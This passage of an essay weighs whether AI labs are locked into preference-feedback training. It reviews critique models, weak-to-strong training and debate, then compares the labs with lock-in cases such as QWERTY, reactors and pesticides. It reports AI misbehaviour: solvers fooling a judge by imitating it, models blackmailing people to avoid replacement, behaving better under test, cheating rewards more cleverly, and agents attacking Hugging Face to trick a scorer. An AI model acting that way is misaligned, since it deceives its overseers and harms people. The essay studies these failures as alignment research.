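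**AI-written critiques.** Another way to help a judge is to have a model point out the flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique short summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's help. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that models' ability to explain flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them. A model might therefore still recognise flaws that it doesn't report.

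Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that critiques could be checked against known bugs, and then to rank critiques of the altered code. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained a critic, CriticGPT, with PPO. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The critic also flagged hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. It sometimes invented bugs, but contractors working with it invented fewer and caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone.

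CriticGPT is the best evidence for Christiano's claim about shared parts. It started from the same checkpoint as the ChatGPT models in the experiment, went through similar training steps, drew on the same pool of contractors, and used a reward model trained partly on ChatGPT's comparisons. In *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to build such critics into its RLHF labelling pipeline, but it did not name any released model trained on the resulting labels.

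**Weak-to-strong training.** Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, also at OpenAI, asked what happens if the judge stays weak. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They then measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one recovered:

gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

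The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student recovers half the gap. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. It recovered nearly 80% with an added training term that rewarded confident predictions.

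The result was much poorer for predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer, using OpenAI's own comparison data. This task matters most for carrying preference feedback forward, because a reward model has to do it. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

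Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an alignment method in 2018. With enough rounds, a limited judge could in principle check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, including many far too hard for the judge to solve. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that a lab also needs a way to train a model to find the answer.

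Experiments were slow to show a benefit from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier tests. In 2022, debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on reading questions. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Results in 2024 were positive when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, and mixed otherwise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still presents debate as an alternative to the human and AI feedback that current training pipelines often use.

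Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model through debate. One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved a mathematics problem and another copy criticised the solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six votes went to the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

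Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text written as if by the judge or another participant. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers directly gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. With a critic, accuracy also held up as training went on, which is more useful than the higher peak because a lab without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

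When critics in debate training could write as much as they liked, they beat the solver by overwhelming the judge with long replies. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will by default lead players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. They call the work an encouraging early step and name no released model trained this way.

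| Method | What it reused from RLHF | Publicly known use in training a released model, by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification (2018) | Nothing in the toy experiments | None |
| Book summaries (2021) | Labellers, comparisons, reward model, reinforcement learning | None |
| AI-written critiques (2022, 2024) | In 2024, nearly the whole pipeline | OpenAI began adding critics to its labelling in 2024 but named no model |
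| Weak-to-strong training (2023) | ChatGPT comparison data, for one of the three kinds of task | None |
| Debate (2026) | AI judges, reinforcement learning | None |

Labs don't publish full training recipes, so "none" means that no lab is known to have announced it.

### Why so little reached released models

Richard Ngo's recollection that the step after RLHF more or less never came is close to right about products but too strong about research. The next steps may have been harder than Christiano expected, or RLHF may have taken up the people and attention that were supposed to move on from it.

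In the comments, Christiano gave evidence that debate and task-splitting were hard to get working. He wrote that he had expected both to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude, which he called the big miscalculation. He granted that this supports the best argument against his early work, that researchers could have left RLHF until others got to it and meanwhile worked on ideas that suit small models. Several later results fit his explanation. Critiques improved with model size, and debate produced a clear training benefit only with a far more capable model than GPT-3. RLHF on language models was also late, by the same factor of about 2.5, so the delay was not unique to its successors.

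The argument that RLHF took researchers' time away from other methods rests mostly on who worked on what. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and go beyond it through debate. His team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, after building a lot of infrastructure, and he later left for DeepMind. Christiano took over and led a follow-up that made the method look ready for products, and some of the team then turned to applying it. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang are the first two names on both the book-summary paper and the InstructGPT paper, so working on one left them less time for the other.

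But product work did not stop Wu and Ouyang from also working on the 2022 critique paper, which came out a few months after InstructGPT. OpenAI's superalignment teams, which worked on overseeing systems more capable than people, produced the weak-to-strong and CriticGPT work. If RLHF had taken up all of the alignment effort, there would be fewer of these papers. It is harder to rule out that research continues but nobody has time to take promising results into production, because labs don't publish how many people work on what.

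Difficulty alone explains most of the individual cases. The book model got worse when its makers trained it further, and the weak-to-strong researchers advised against using their own methods. Critiques are the exception, since they worked on real training data and OpenAI said in the same month that it was starting to adopt them. They also required the least change from the lab, because labellers still rank answers and a reward model still learns from the rankings. This is the carry-over Christiano predicted, although it improved the existing method rather than replacing it.

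Debate would be a bigger change, and model size no longer explains why released models aren't trained with it. Kenton and colleagues report that it needs more training steps and more complicated code than training a single model with an AI judge. On mathematics it also scored below training on the correct answers, so a lab that has those answers has no reason to use debate there. Debate would be valuable for tasks without known answers, but they say the most critical question is whether its benefit carries over to those tasks.

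## The case that labs stay only because nothing better is available

Labs still train on preference feedback, but that alone doesn't show that past investment keeps them there. A lab with no attachment to the method would also keep it if every alternative were worse, or too little better to justify switching. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made the same argument against well-known stories of inferior technologies that won, such as the QWERTY keyboard. To show lock-in, someone has to identify a better method that the lab passed over.

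### When switching pays

Suppose a lab has spent 50 units on its preference-feedback system, which brings in 10 units a year. An alternative would cost 5 to build and bring in 12 a year. Over three years the alternative would bring in 6 more than the current system, which is enough to cover the cost of building it. Over two years it would bring in only 4 more, so the lab should keep its current system. The 50 is a sunk cost and doesn't affect either calculation. People in experiments often let sunk costs sway them, but a lab that ignored the 50 would still keep its current system in the two-year case.

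Past investment can still matter by changing the cost of building an alternative. If parts of the old system cover 60% of the work, the alternative costs only 2, and switching also pays off over two years. Christiano expects this kind of saving from the parts that RLHF shares with debate, so early investment can lead a lab to switch sooner.

| Period | Extra yield from the alternative | Net gain if building costs 5 | Net gain if building costs 2 |
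|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Three years | 6 | 1 | 4 |

In general, switching is worthwhile if the lab expects to use the new method for longer than the building cost divided by the extra yield per year. With an extra yield of 2 per year, that threshold is 2.5 years if the building cost is 5 and one year if it is 2.

Doubt about the alternative lengthens the time a lab must expect to use it before switching is worthwhile. If the alternative has an 80% chance of yielding 12 a year and a 20% chance of yielding 8, it yields 11.2 on average, or 1.2 more than the old system. If switching costs 5, the lab would have to expect more than four years of use to recover that cost. A cheap trial that settled the doubt early would shorten this period.

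### How short horizons and races delay a change

Many people at AI labs don't expect any method to stay in use for four years. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. In the same interview, excerpted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that recent data were consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled in 6 to 12 months. If a method that would have stayed current for three years now lasts 18 months, the alternative in the example brings in 3 more units instead of 6, which no longer covers the 5.

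But the same progress also reduces the work of building a new method. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, was writing almost all of the research code, which people had mostly written by hand at the start of 2025. If this halves the work to 2.5 units, 3 extra units again outweigh it, so faster progress doesn't automatically favour the old method.

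A race adds another cost. Suppose that changing method delays a release, and the lab loses 2 units' worth of customers to a rival. The cost rises from 5 to 7, and the lab needs three and a half years of use to recover it. If all the labs changed at once, none would lose customers to the others, and three years would be enough again. Each lab could therefore be right to wait even though all would prefer to move together.

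People in the industry describe this pressure. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reports that a broad group of industry leaders called in July 2026 for government action and international cooperation on the pace of development, because they feared that rivals would otherwise have reason to race into danger. According to *Οι προειδοποιήσεις για την εκτός ελέγχου ΑΙ* (2026), from the Greek news site Newsbeast, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that the company was caught in a race because it believed nobody else would act responsibly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, who points out that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Calvin later commented that "you can't do safety from second place". These statements are about the overall speed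 of development, so they apply to training methods only to the extent that changing methods would slow a lab down.

A lab with a short planning horizon can also miss the failure that matters most here. Suppose the old method stops working in the third year because models have outgrown it. Over three years, staying brings in 20 and switching brings in 31 after the building cost. Over two years, staying brings in 20 and switching brings in 19. A lab that plans two years ahead will therefore keep the method until it fails, even if past spending does not bias its decision.

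These sums assume the benefit arrives steadily over time, which suits a product better than it suits safety. A better alignment method might be worth most when a lab first trains a system its staff can no longer supervise. If that moment is a year away, the short horizon doesn't reduce the benefit, as long as the lab can finish the method in time. A lab that believed Christiano's estimate would have a strong reason to work on alternatives now, even if the yearly sums favored waiting.

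### Whether current methods are good enough

In March 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported the views of several researchers who think labs have little need to switch. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, said he had left his job in December because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. Leike argued that labs can improve their safeguards step by step as their models improve.

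Leike's essay supports this with results from an automated audit, Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment. One AI model puts the model being tested into a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Earlier that year, Leike had been worried enough to write an internal memo, which he says did not age well.

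He thinks the main lesson is that simple fixes work. Earlier models would often blackmail people to avoid being replaced. To stop this, Anthropic made example answers, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward models. The rate fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when he wrote. Preference-feedback training ordinarily uses reward-model data, so part of the fix used what the lab already had. A lab that can fix its problems this easily has little reason to build something else.

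Leike calls the audit "very imperfect". One weakness is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, and the final model was less aware of them and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness played a minor part in the improvement, but he was judging his own company's models with its own tools.

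Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, from November 2025, goes further and concludes that "the tools we have now will probably suffice". He cites an experiment in which strong instructions for or against misbehaviour pushed its rate to almost 100% or almost 0%, which he takes to mean that models misbehave mostly when they think someone wants them to. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained detectors to find signs of lying in a model's internals, used the detectors to build a reward model and trained a model against it. Lying fell from 25% to 5%. This small example of using model internals to guide training relied on the same kind of reward model and reinforcement learning as RLHF.

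The objection he takes most seriously is that today's models may behave well only because they can't yet take over. He answers that they also can't keep such plans out of their written reasoning, and researchers have never seen any there. This is decent evidence about the models of 2025, but weaker evidence about models that could hide their plans, which are the ones in dispute.

He also wrote that models cheated on their rewards much less than he had expected and that each release seemed to reduce the problem. That claim has not held up well. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, partly to learn how to trick the system that scored them, as Mother Jones describes. But the agents were working on cybersecurity problems with an automatic scorer, so the incident is weak evidence about whether preference feedback in particular had failed.

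### What the critics add

The people who doubt that current methods will last mostly accept that these methods work on current models. Leike says that labs are doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, told Transformer that the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that much of today's approach would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability.

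Their doubts had grown sharper by late 2026. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes a September post in which Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A few days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In three public lectures in November, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano called the available fixes "promising but partial". According to the accompanying summary, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but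 gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

These are serious warnings from people with inside knowledge, but they support the view that nothing better is available. Pachocki suggests building automated researchers to work on alignment while people stay involved, and he hopes that labs will slow down voluntarily. Christiano's own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail. Neither proposal is a finished method that a lab could adopt next month. The calculations above also leave out the option of slowing down. A lab with a failing method and no replacement can stop scaling, and its past investment in preference feedback has little effect on that decision.

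The most direct evidence that a lab looked for a better method and didn't find one comes from Leike. His team spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear-cut right answer, and made little progress. Their lab had money, capable models and a strong interest in success. This is one team's account, but it fits the limited results of weak-to-strong training and debate.

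### Would researchers move to a clearly better method?

One contributor to a forum discussion of lock-in in AI research made a similar argument about researchers in general, using the example of a time when people usually wrote reward functions by hand. The contributor granted that familiar software libraries and textbooks could keep researchers attached to that habit, but argued that the attachment would be weak because researchers would flock to learned reward models if DeepMind showed beyond doubt that they were better.

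Learned reward models were the new method in that example, and they are now part of the established one. Other labs copied RLHF after OpenAI's 2022 results, even though they had invested in older ways of training language models. The example supports the forum argument, but only for cases where the advantage is large and easy to see.

Most new methods don't start with such a large advantage. Someone has to test them against the method everyone already uses, and the test may favour that method.

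### Why the comparison may favour the established method

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that once a type of model wins recognition, more researchers work on it, adapt it to new uses and find better settings for it, so its results improve. This is a legitimate way to make progress, but it doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved on other approaches. A completely new approach then has to compete immediately with methods that people have tuned for years.

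A hypothetical example shows how this could mislead a lab. Suppose any method's score is its ceiling minus 20/(1 + n), where n is the number of years of tuning. An established method with a ceiling of 80 and four years of tuning scores 76. A new method with a ceiling of 85 scores 65 at first and 75 after a year, then overtakes the established method during its second year. A lab that reviews projects every twelve months would cancel the new method at its first review because it would still be behind.

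Dehghani and colleagues also tested how much the choice of tasks affects which model ranks first. They took about 55 language models and recalculated their average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, using every possible combination of four tasks. Across the 70 combinations, six different models came first. On another set of tasks, which tests how models handle long inputs, they left out a different task each of four times and got three different winners.

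A popular set of tasks can favour one type of model for years. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, ask a model to compare two or more pieces of text, which suits the Transformer design that most language models use. Reviewers still expected results on GLUE, so new designs had to do well on it.

The experiments show that rankings depend on which tasks people choose. They don't measure how much of a lead comes from tuning, which matters most for the lock-in argument. They also compare model designs rather than training methods. There are scattered signs that task choice and tuning also affect rankings in alignment research.

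- **Unequal effort.** Greenblatt told Transformer in 2026 that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. OpenAI's weak-to-strong training did much better on language tasks after its makers added one training term, so anyone who had judged the method by its first version would have underrated it.
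- **Tasks chosen for convenience.** Leike says that his team doesn't know why its work on fuzzy tasks stalled. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had nothing to improve. If so, the tasks that happened to have labels may have hidden the value of the techniques.
- **Scores that match the old method.** Developers often measure assistants by asking people which answer they prefer. RLHF trains for exactly that, so a method that made models more accurate but less persuasive could lose such a comparison.

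None of this shows that labs are neglecting a better method. Greenblatt is one researcher giving an impression, and labs don't publish how much tuning each method received. Part of the established method's lead is also a good reason to keep it, because a lab that switched would have to do the missing tuning. The lead biases the decision only when managers treat a new method's untuned score as the best it can do.

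A method with a very large advantage would do better on almost any test, as RLHF did, so the objection is weakest there. It is strongest when a method is better mainly on tasks that people can't judge well. Preference feedback should fail first on those tasks, but nobody could show beyond doubt that the new method was better, so the forum argument is not very reassuring.

### What a fair comparison would need

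A lab choosing a method for its next model should compare how well each method scores today and account for the money and work needed to switch. To decide which method deserves more research, it needs to know how fast each one improves with effort. It should give both teams the same additional staff time, computing power and trial runs, and measure the scores several times along the way. In the invented example, another year of tuning adds less than 1 point to the old method and 10 to the new one. Those gains are much more useful to a manager planning research than the scores of 76 and 65.

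The teams should agree on the tasks before they see any results, and someone with no stake in either method should help choose them. The teams should also check whether dropping some of the tasks changes the winner. Dehghani and colleagues recommend clear guidelines for comparisons, tests of statistical significance and benchmarks that people keep updating. Significance tests matter because the difference between methods can be small, as it was between the peak scores with and without a critic in Google DeepMind's debate experiment.

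The final score must also come from something other than the judgments used in training. For mathematics or code, researchers can hide the correct answers from the judge and use them only at the end, as the DeepMind team did. For tasks without known answers, they could use weak judges during training and ask experts with far more time to mark the results. When the work is too advanced for any expert to mark, a lab would have to compare methods on weaker models and judge whether the ranking will hold for stronger ones.

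## What the history of technology shows about early commitments

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether a market can settle on a worse technology because it happened to gain users first. The debate began with typewriters, cars and railways, and later studies examined nuclear reactors and pest control. It is relevant to AI labs because it gave rise to the idea of lock-in and to an exact condition for when people who prefer one technology will choose another.

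### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The condition comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined a large number of people who replace worn-out equipment one after another. Each must choose technology A or technology B when the old machine gives out, and then keeps it. Half of them, the R-adopters, have a natural preference for A. The other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each technology improves as more people use it:

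| Adopter | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R, prefers A | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S, prefers B | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r and s measure how much each earlier user adds. An S-adopter chooses A, against a natural preference for B, when

aS + s × nA > bS + s × nB

which rearranges to

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

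If aS = 8, bS = 10 and s = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2/0.1, or 20, so an S-adopter picks A once A leads by more than 20 users. R-adopters already prefer A, so from then on everyone chooses A and B never recovers.

Until then, A's lead behaves like a running count of fair coin tosses, rising by one when an R-adopter arrives and falling by one when an S-adopter does. Suppose the R-adopters' preference is milder, with aR = 9, bR = 8 and r = 0.1, so that they switch to B once it leads by more than 10. The contest ends when A is 21 ahead or B is 11 ahead. Starting from zero, A gets 21 ahead first with probability 11/(11 + 21), about 34%, and the contest lasts 231 adopters on average. B is the better technology overall, because R-adopters lose only 1 each by using it, while S-adopters lose 2 each by using A. The market still settles on A about one time in three, even though every adopter chooses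 sensibly.

A small subsidy can't undo the result. When A leads by 100, an S-adopter who chooses A gains 10 from the lead and gives up 2, so a subsidy for B has to exceed 8 to change that choice. When A leads by 200, it has to exceed 18.

Lock-in in Arthur's model depends on returns that keep rising. If a technology becomes more expensive as more people adopt it, as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites run out, the two technologies share the market. They can also share it if the gains from experience stop at some level of adoption. The model also assumes that adopters cannot wait and that nobody owns either technology. The journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that rational guesses about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse.

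Arthur thinks the most common real case of lock-in doesn't depend on chance. People adopt a technology because it suits their conditions and build habits and equipment around it, and then the conditions change. His examples include the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN. In the numbers above, if the first 30 adopters all want A and everyone afterwards would prefer B by 2 points, the later ones still choose A, because A's lead of 30 is more than the 20 needed to outweigh that preference. This case is the closest match to the lock-in claim about labs. Preference feedback suited models whose work people could judge, and the claim is about what happens when people can no longer judge it.

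### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known historical example is the arrangement of letters on a keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, built a typewriter whose type bars jammed when struck in quick succession. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), he spent six years improving the machine, rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout within months. QWERTY's early lead was tiny, with probably not many more than 5,000 machines in the United States in 1880. Rivals soon sold typewriters with no type bars to jam, and some of these had a more sensible keyboard, with a main row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

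In David's account, QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and was taught on the Remington keyboard from the start. Typists now needed machines that matched their training, so every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and every machine sold gave new typists more reason to learn the layout. Typists could not easily relearn, but by then manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

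David also makes the stronger claim that employers kept QWERTY even though switching would have saved them money. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a different layout in 1932, and David writes that US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He argues that employers didn't switch because a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

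Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed records of typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. If they are right, QWERTY's survival is not a failure that needs explaining. Windows, iPhones and Android phones now all offer Dvorak, and people can switch without persuading an employer or a typing school to change too, yet most stay with QWERTY, as the BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* points out. This gives Liebowitz and Margolis some support, because it shows that coordination isn't what keeps people on QWERTY now. It doesn't show how good Dvorak is, since people may stay because relearning is a nuisance.

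Newer work has mostly been about where the QWERTY layout came from. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic search experiments to test some of the stories about its origins. He found strong support for David's and Arthur's view that particular historical circumstances shaped it. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that the layout was designed deliberately and fitted its makers' strategy for protecting their inventions. They also write that David's article left many readers with two misconceptions. These studies don't settle whether typists are worse off, because a layout can owe its success to early events and still be about as good as any other. The lock-in claim about labs depends on how good the early choice is compared with the alternatives, rather than on why it succeeded.

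### Avoidable and unavoidable mistakes

In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. These are three things people mean when they say that an early choice shaped a later outcome. The right-hand column below applies each to an AI lab.

| Degree | What happened | What it would look like at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice affects later ones, with no loss overall | The lab keeps its method because changing would cost more than a better one would bring in |
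| Second | The choice was sensible given what people knew, and later turned out worse | In 2028 the lab learns that debate would have served it better from 2025 |
| Third | People knew of a better option that they could afford, and did not take it | The lab's own tests favour another method by more than the cost of changing, and it carries on as before |

Only third-degree path dependence involves a mistake that someone could have avoided, and the lock-in claim requires it. Liebowitz and Margolis say that a firm that keeps using older equipment because new equipment would cost more is an example of the first degree. They complain that writers often establish one of the weaker forms, which are common, and let readers become just as confident in the strong one.

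They also doubt that the strong version happens often. In one of Arthur's examples, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and becomes the better choice for everyone once more than thirty people use it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that adopters who know these payoffs and expect enough others to join them will all choose B. If nobody knows the payoffs, choosing A is not an avoidable mistake. The strong version requires somebody to know enough to see the better option and still fail to profit from it. An owner of B could profit, for example, by paying early users to join and earning the money back from later ones.

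In home video, an early leader lost its lead quickly. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA introduced the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States. Sony had chosen a cassette the size of a paperback, and the larger VHS cassette held more tape, so RCA could offer four hours of recording when Betamax offered two. Shoppers could easily compare recording times, but there is no similarly simple way to see the benefit of a training method that makes a model more truthful on questions where nobody can check the answers.

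Arthur's remarks on cars show why the strong version of the lock-in claim is hard to prove even where it might be true. He writes that petrol cars gained their decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs appeared that were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam engine could weigh about as much as an ordinary car engine and use no more fuel, perhaps less. Arthur is right to advise caution about such engineering claims, because nobody gave steam cars the seventy years of development that petrol cars received. Liebowitz and Margolis ask for proof that people passed over a better option they knew about, which is hard to give when nobody developed the alternative. A lab faces the same difficulty when it compares a new method with one it has tuned for years.

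### Experiments with competing platforms

An experimenter can avoid this difficulty by deciding in advance which option is better. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan did this in laboratory experiments on competing platforms, services whose value to each user depends on who else joins. They also controlled the size of the worse platform's head start. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), players never got stuck on the worse platform in sixty runs. This held even when it had a substantial first-mover advantage, as HKUST (2010), Hossain's university in Hong Kong, also reports. In a follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers* (2011), Hossain, Minor and Morgan similarly found that when platforms differed mainly in quality, the market always tipped to the more efficient one, even where theory allowed both to survive.

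Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, showed that this result disappears after seemingly unimportant increases in what players receive when they have not settled on the same platform. By the usual measures, these increases made neither platform better or riskier, so theory gives no reason to expect players to behave differently. The experiments show that groups can escape a bad early choice, but that nobody can yet predict very well when they will.

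The platform experiments also make switching look easier than it would be for training methods. The experimenters had determined which platform was better before play began. For a lab comparing preference feedback with debate, most of the work is finding out which is better.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power involves fewer and larger decisions than keyboards do. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, asks why light water dominates the market although people consider it inferior to other designs. He attributes this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early for its submarines and developed it heavily. The design already had a long head start when power companies began to buy reactors.

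The light water reactor's success was not obvious at first. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make one such type, the gas-graphite reactor, the basis of the world's nuclear programmes, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. The French Atomic Energy Commission sold the last one, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them.

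The market as a whole may have settled on a worse reactor design, which Arthur's model predicts can happen. Heavy past investment kept the British and French bodies on gas-graphite reactors for about 15 years, until the rival design's lead in orders and experience became too large to overcome. They then moved towards the more widely used design, which on Cowan's account was not the better one. An AI lab could likewise be quick to abandon its own method and still end up, along with every other lab, on a poor one. Evidence that labs copy each other's methods fast therefore doesn't rule out lock-in across the industry.

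Cowan later studied technologies whose merits nobody knows in advance. In his 1991 model, as Liebowitz and Margolis describe it, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces the doubt about how good it is. Both effects favour whichever technology people tried first. A planner responsible for everyone's results might counter this by paying for trials of the neglected technology, because the knowledge helps all later users. Individual buyers have no such reason to go first. A lab falls somewhere between the planner and the buyer, because it can use much of what it learns from a trial in the many models it will train later, but rivals can also learn from whatever it publishes.

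### Chemical pest control

Pest control is closer to the lock-in claim, because the established method visibly failed. Broad-spectrum insecticides kill pests along with the insects that eat or compete with them. In many places the pests then came back without their natural enemies, and farmers sprayed more. Some pests developed resistance, and in some fields a different pest replaced the one the farmer had controlled. By the mid-1960s these problems were plain on farms and in the surrounding countryside. Entomologists responded by developing integrated pest management, which treats chemicals as one tool among many.

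The losses on farms prompted the search for an alternative, but farmers did not generally switch. Thirty years later, the National Research Council's *Ecologically Based Pest Management* (1996) still described resistance in many major pests and frequent pest problems that pesticides had caused or made worse. Cowan and Gunby's *Sprayed to Death* (1996) used the theory of increasing returns to explain why chemical control remained the dominant technology despite claims that integrated pest management was better.

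Farmers kept using pesticides partly because demand for the chemicals rose as they failed. Spraying leaves few natural predators in a field, so the first seasons after a farmer stops can be the worst. Farmers' skills were another reason. Weltagrarbericht, an international assessment of agriculture, links reliance on pesticides to the erosion of farmers' knowledge of how crops and insects interact. According to the same assessment, a farmer's accumulated equipment, knowledge and skills affect her ability to change.

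The third part is who pays for promotion. *Path dependence and implementation strategies for integrated pest management* argues that chemical companies sell their products as private goods and advertise them heavily, while integrated pest management is closer to a public good and lacks such sponsors. Individual farmers also don't pay the full cost of the damage chemicals do.

Labs have counterparts to all of these, to different degrees. Labelling companies sell preference comparisons, whereas a proposal such as debate reaches labs mainly as published research, with no sales force behind it. A lab that hired only specialists in preference feedback would gradually lose the people who could judge an alternative. The parallel with self-reinforcing failure is looser. Because RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, a lab that judges the method by human approval may conclude that it is working.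 Farmers could see that the insects had come back, and more than thirty years of visible failure still hadn't dislodged pesticides, so a lab should worry more about a failure that looks like success.

The comparison with farmers is also limited because they depend on each season's crop for their income, and a bad year can ruin them. A lab can test a new method on a small model without risking the product it earns money from.

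### The hardware lottery

Research methods can also win early and then keep their lead. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, machine learning researcher Sara Hooker named one form of this, in which a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the standard way to train them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for the arithmetic, and other approaches to AI received most of the attention. Deep networks took off around 2012, after researchers learned to run them on graphics chips developed mainly for video games.

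Hooker worries that the hardware lottery is becoming harder to escape. Companies now design chips for the arithmetic of neural networks, so an idea that needs different arithmetic starts further behind than it would have on a general-purpose processor. This is Arthur's model with researchers as the adopters, except that the payoff depends on what chip makers build as well as on the number of earlier users.

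Hooker's lottery argument applies less to the choice among alignment methods than to proposals for a different kind of AI, which would replace all or much of the network. RLHF, debate and training on test results all adjust the same type of network on the same chips, so the hardware gives none of them much advantage. Software makes more of a difference, because code written to score one answer at a time is less suited to a method in which several copies of a model answer each other in turn.

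### Where the comparison with a lab holds and where it breaks

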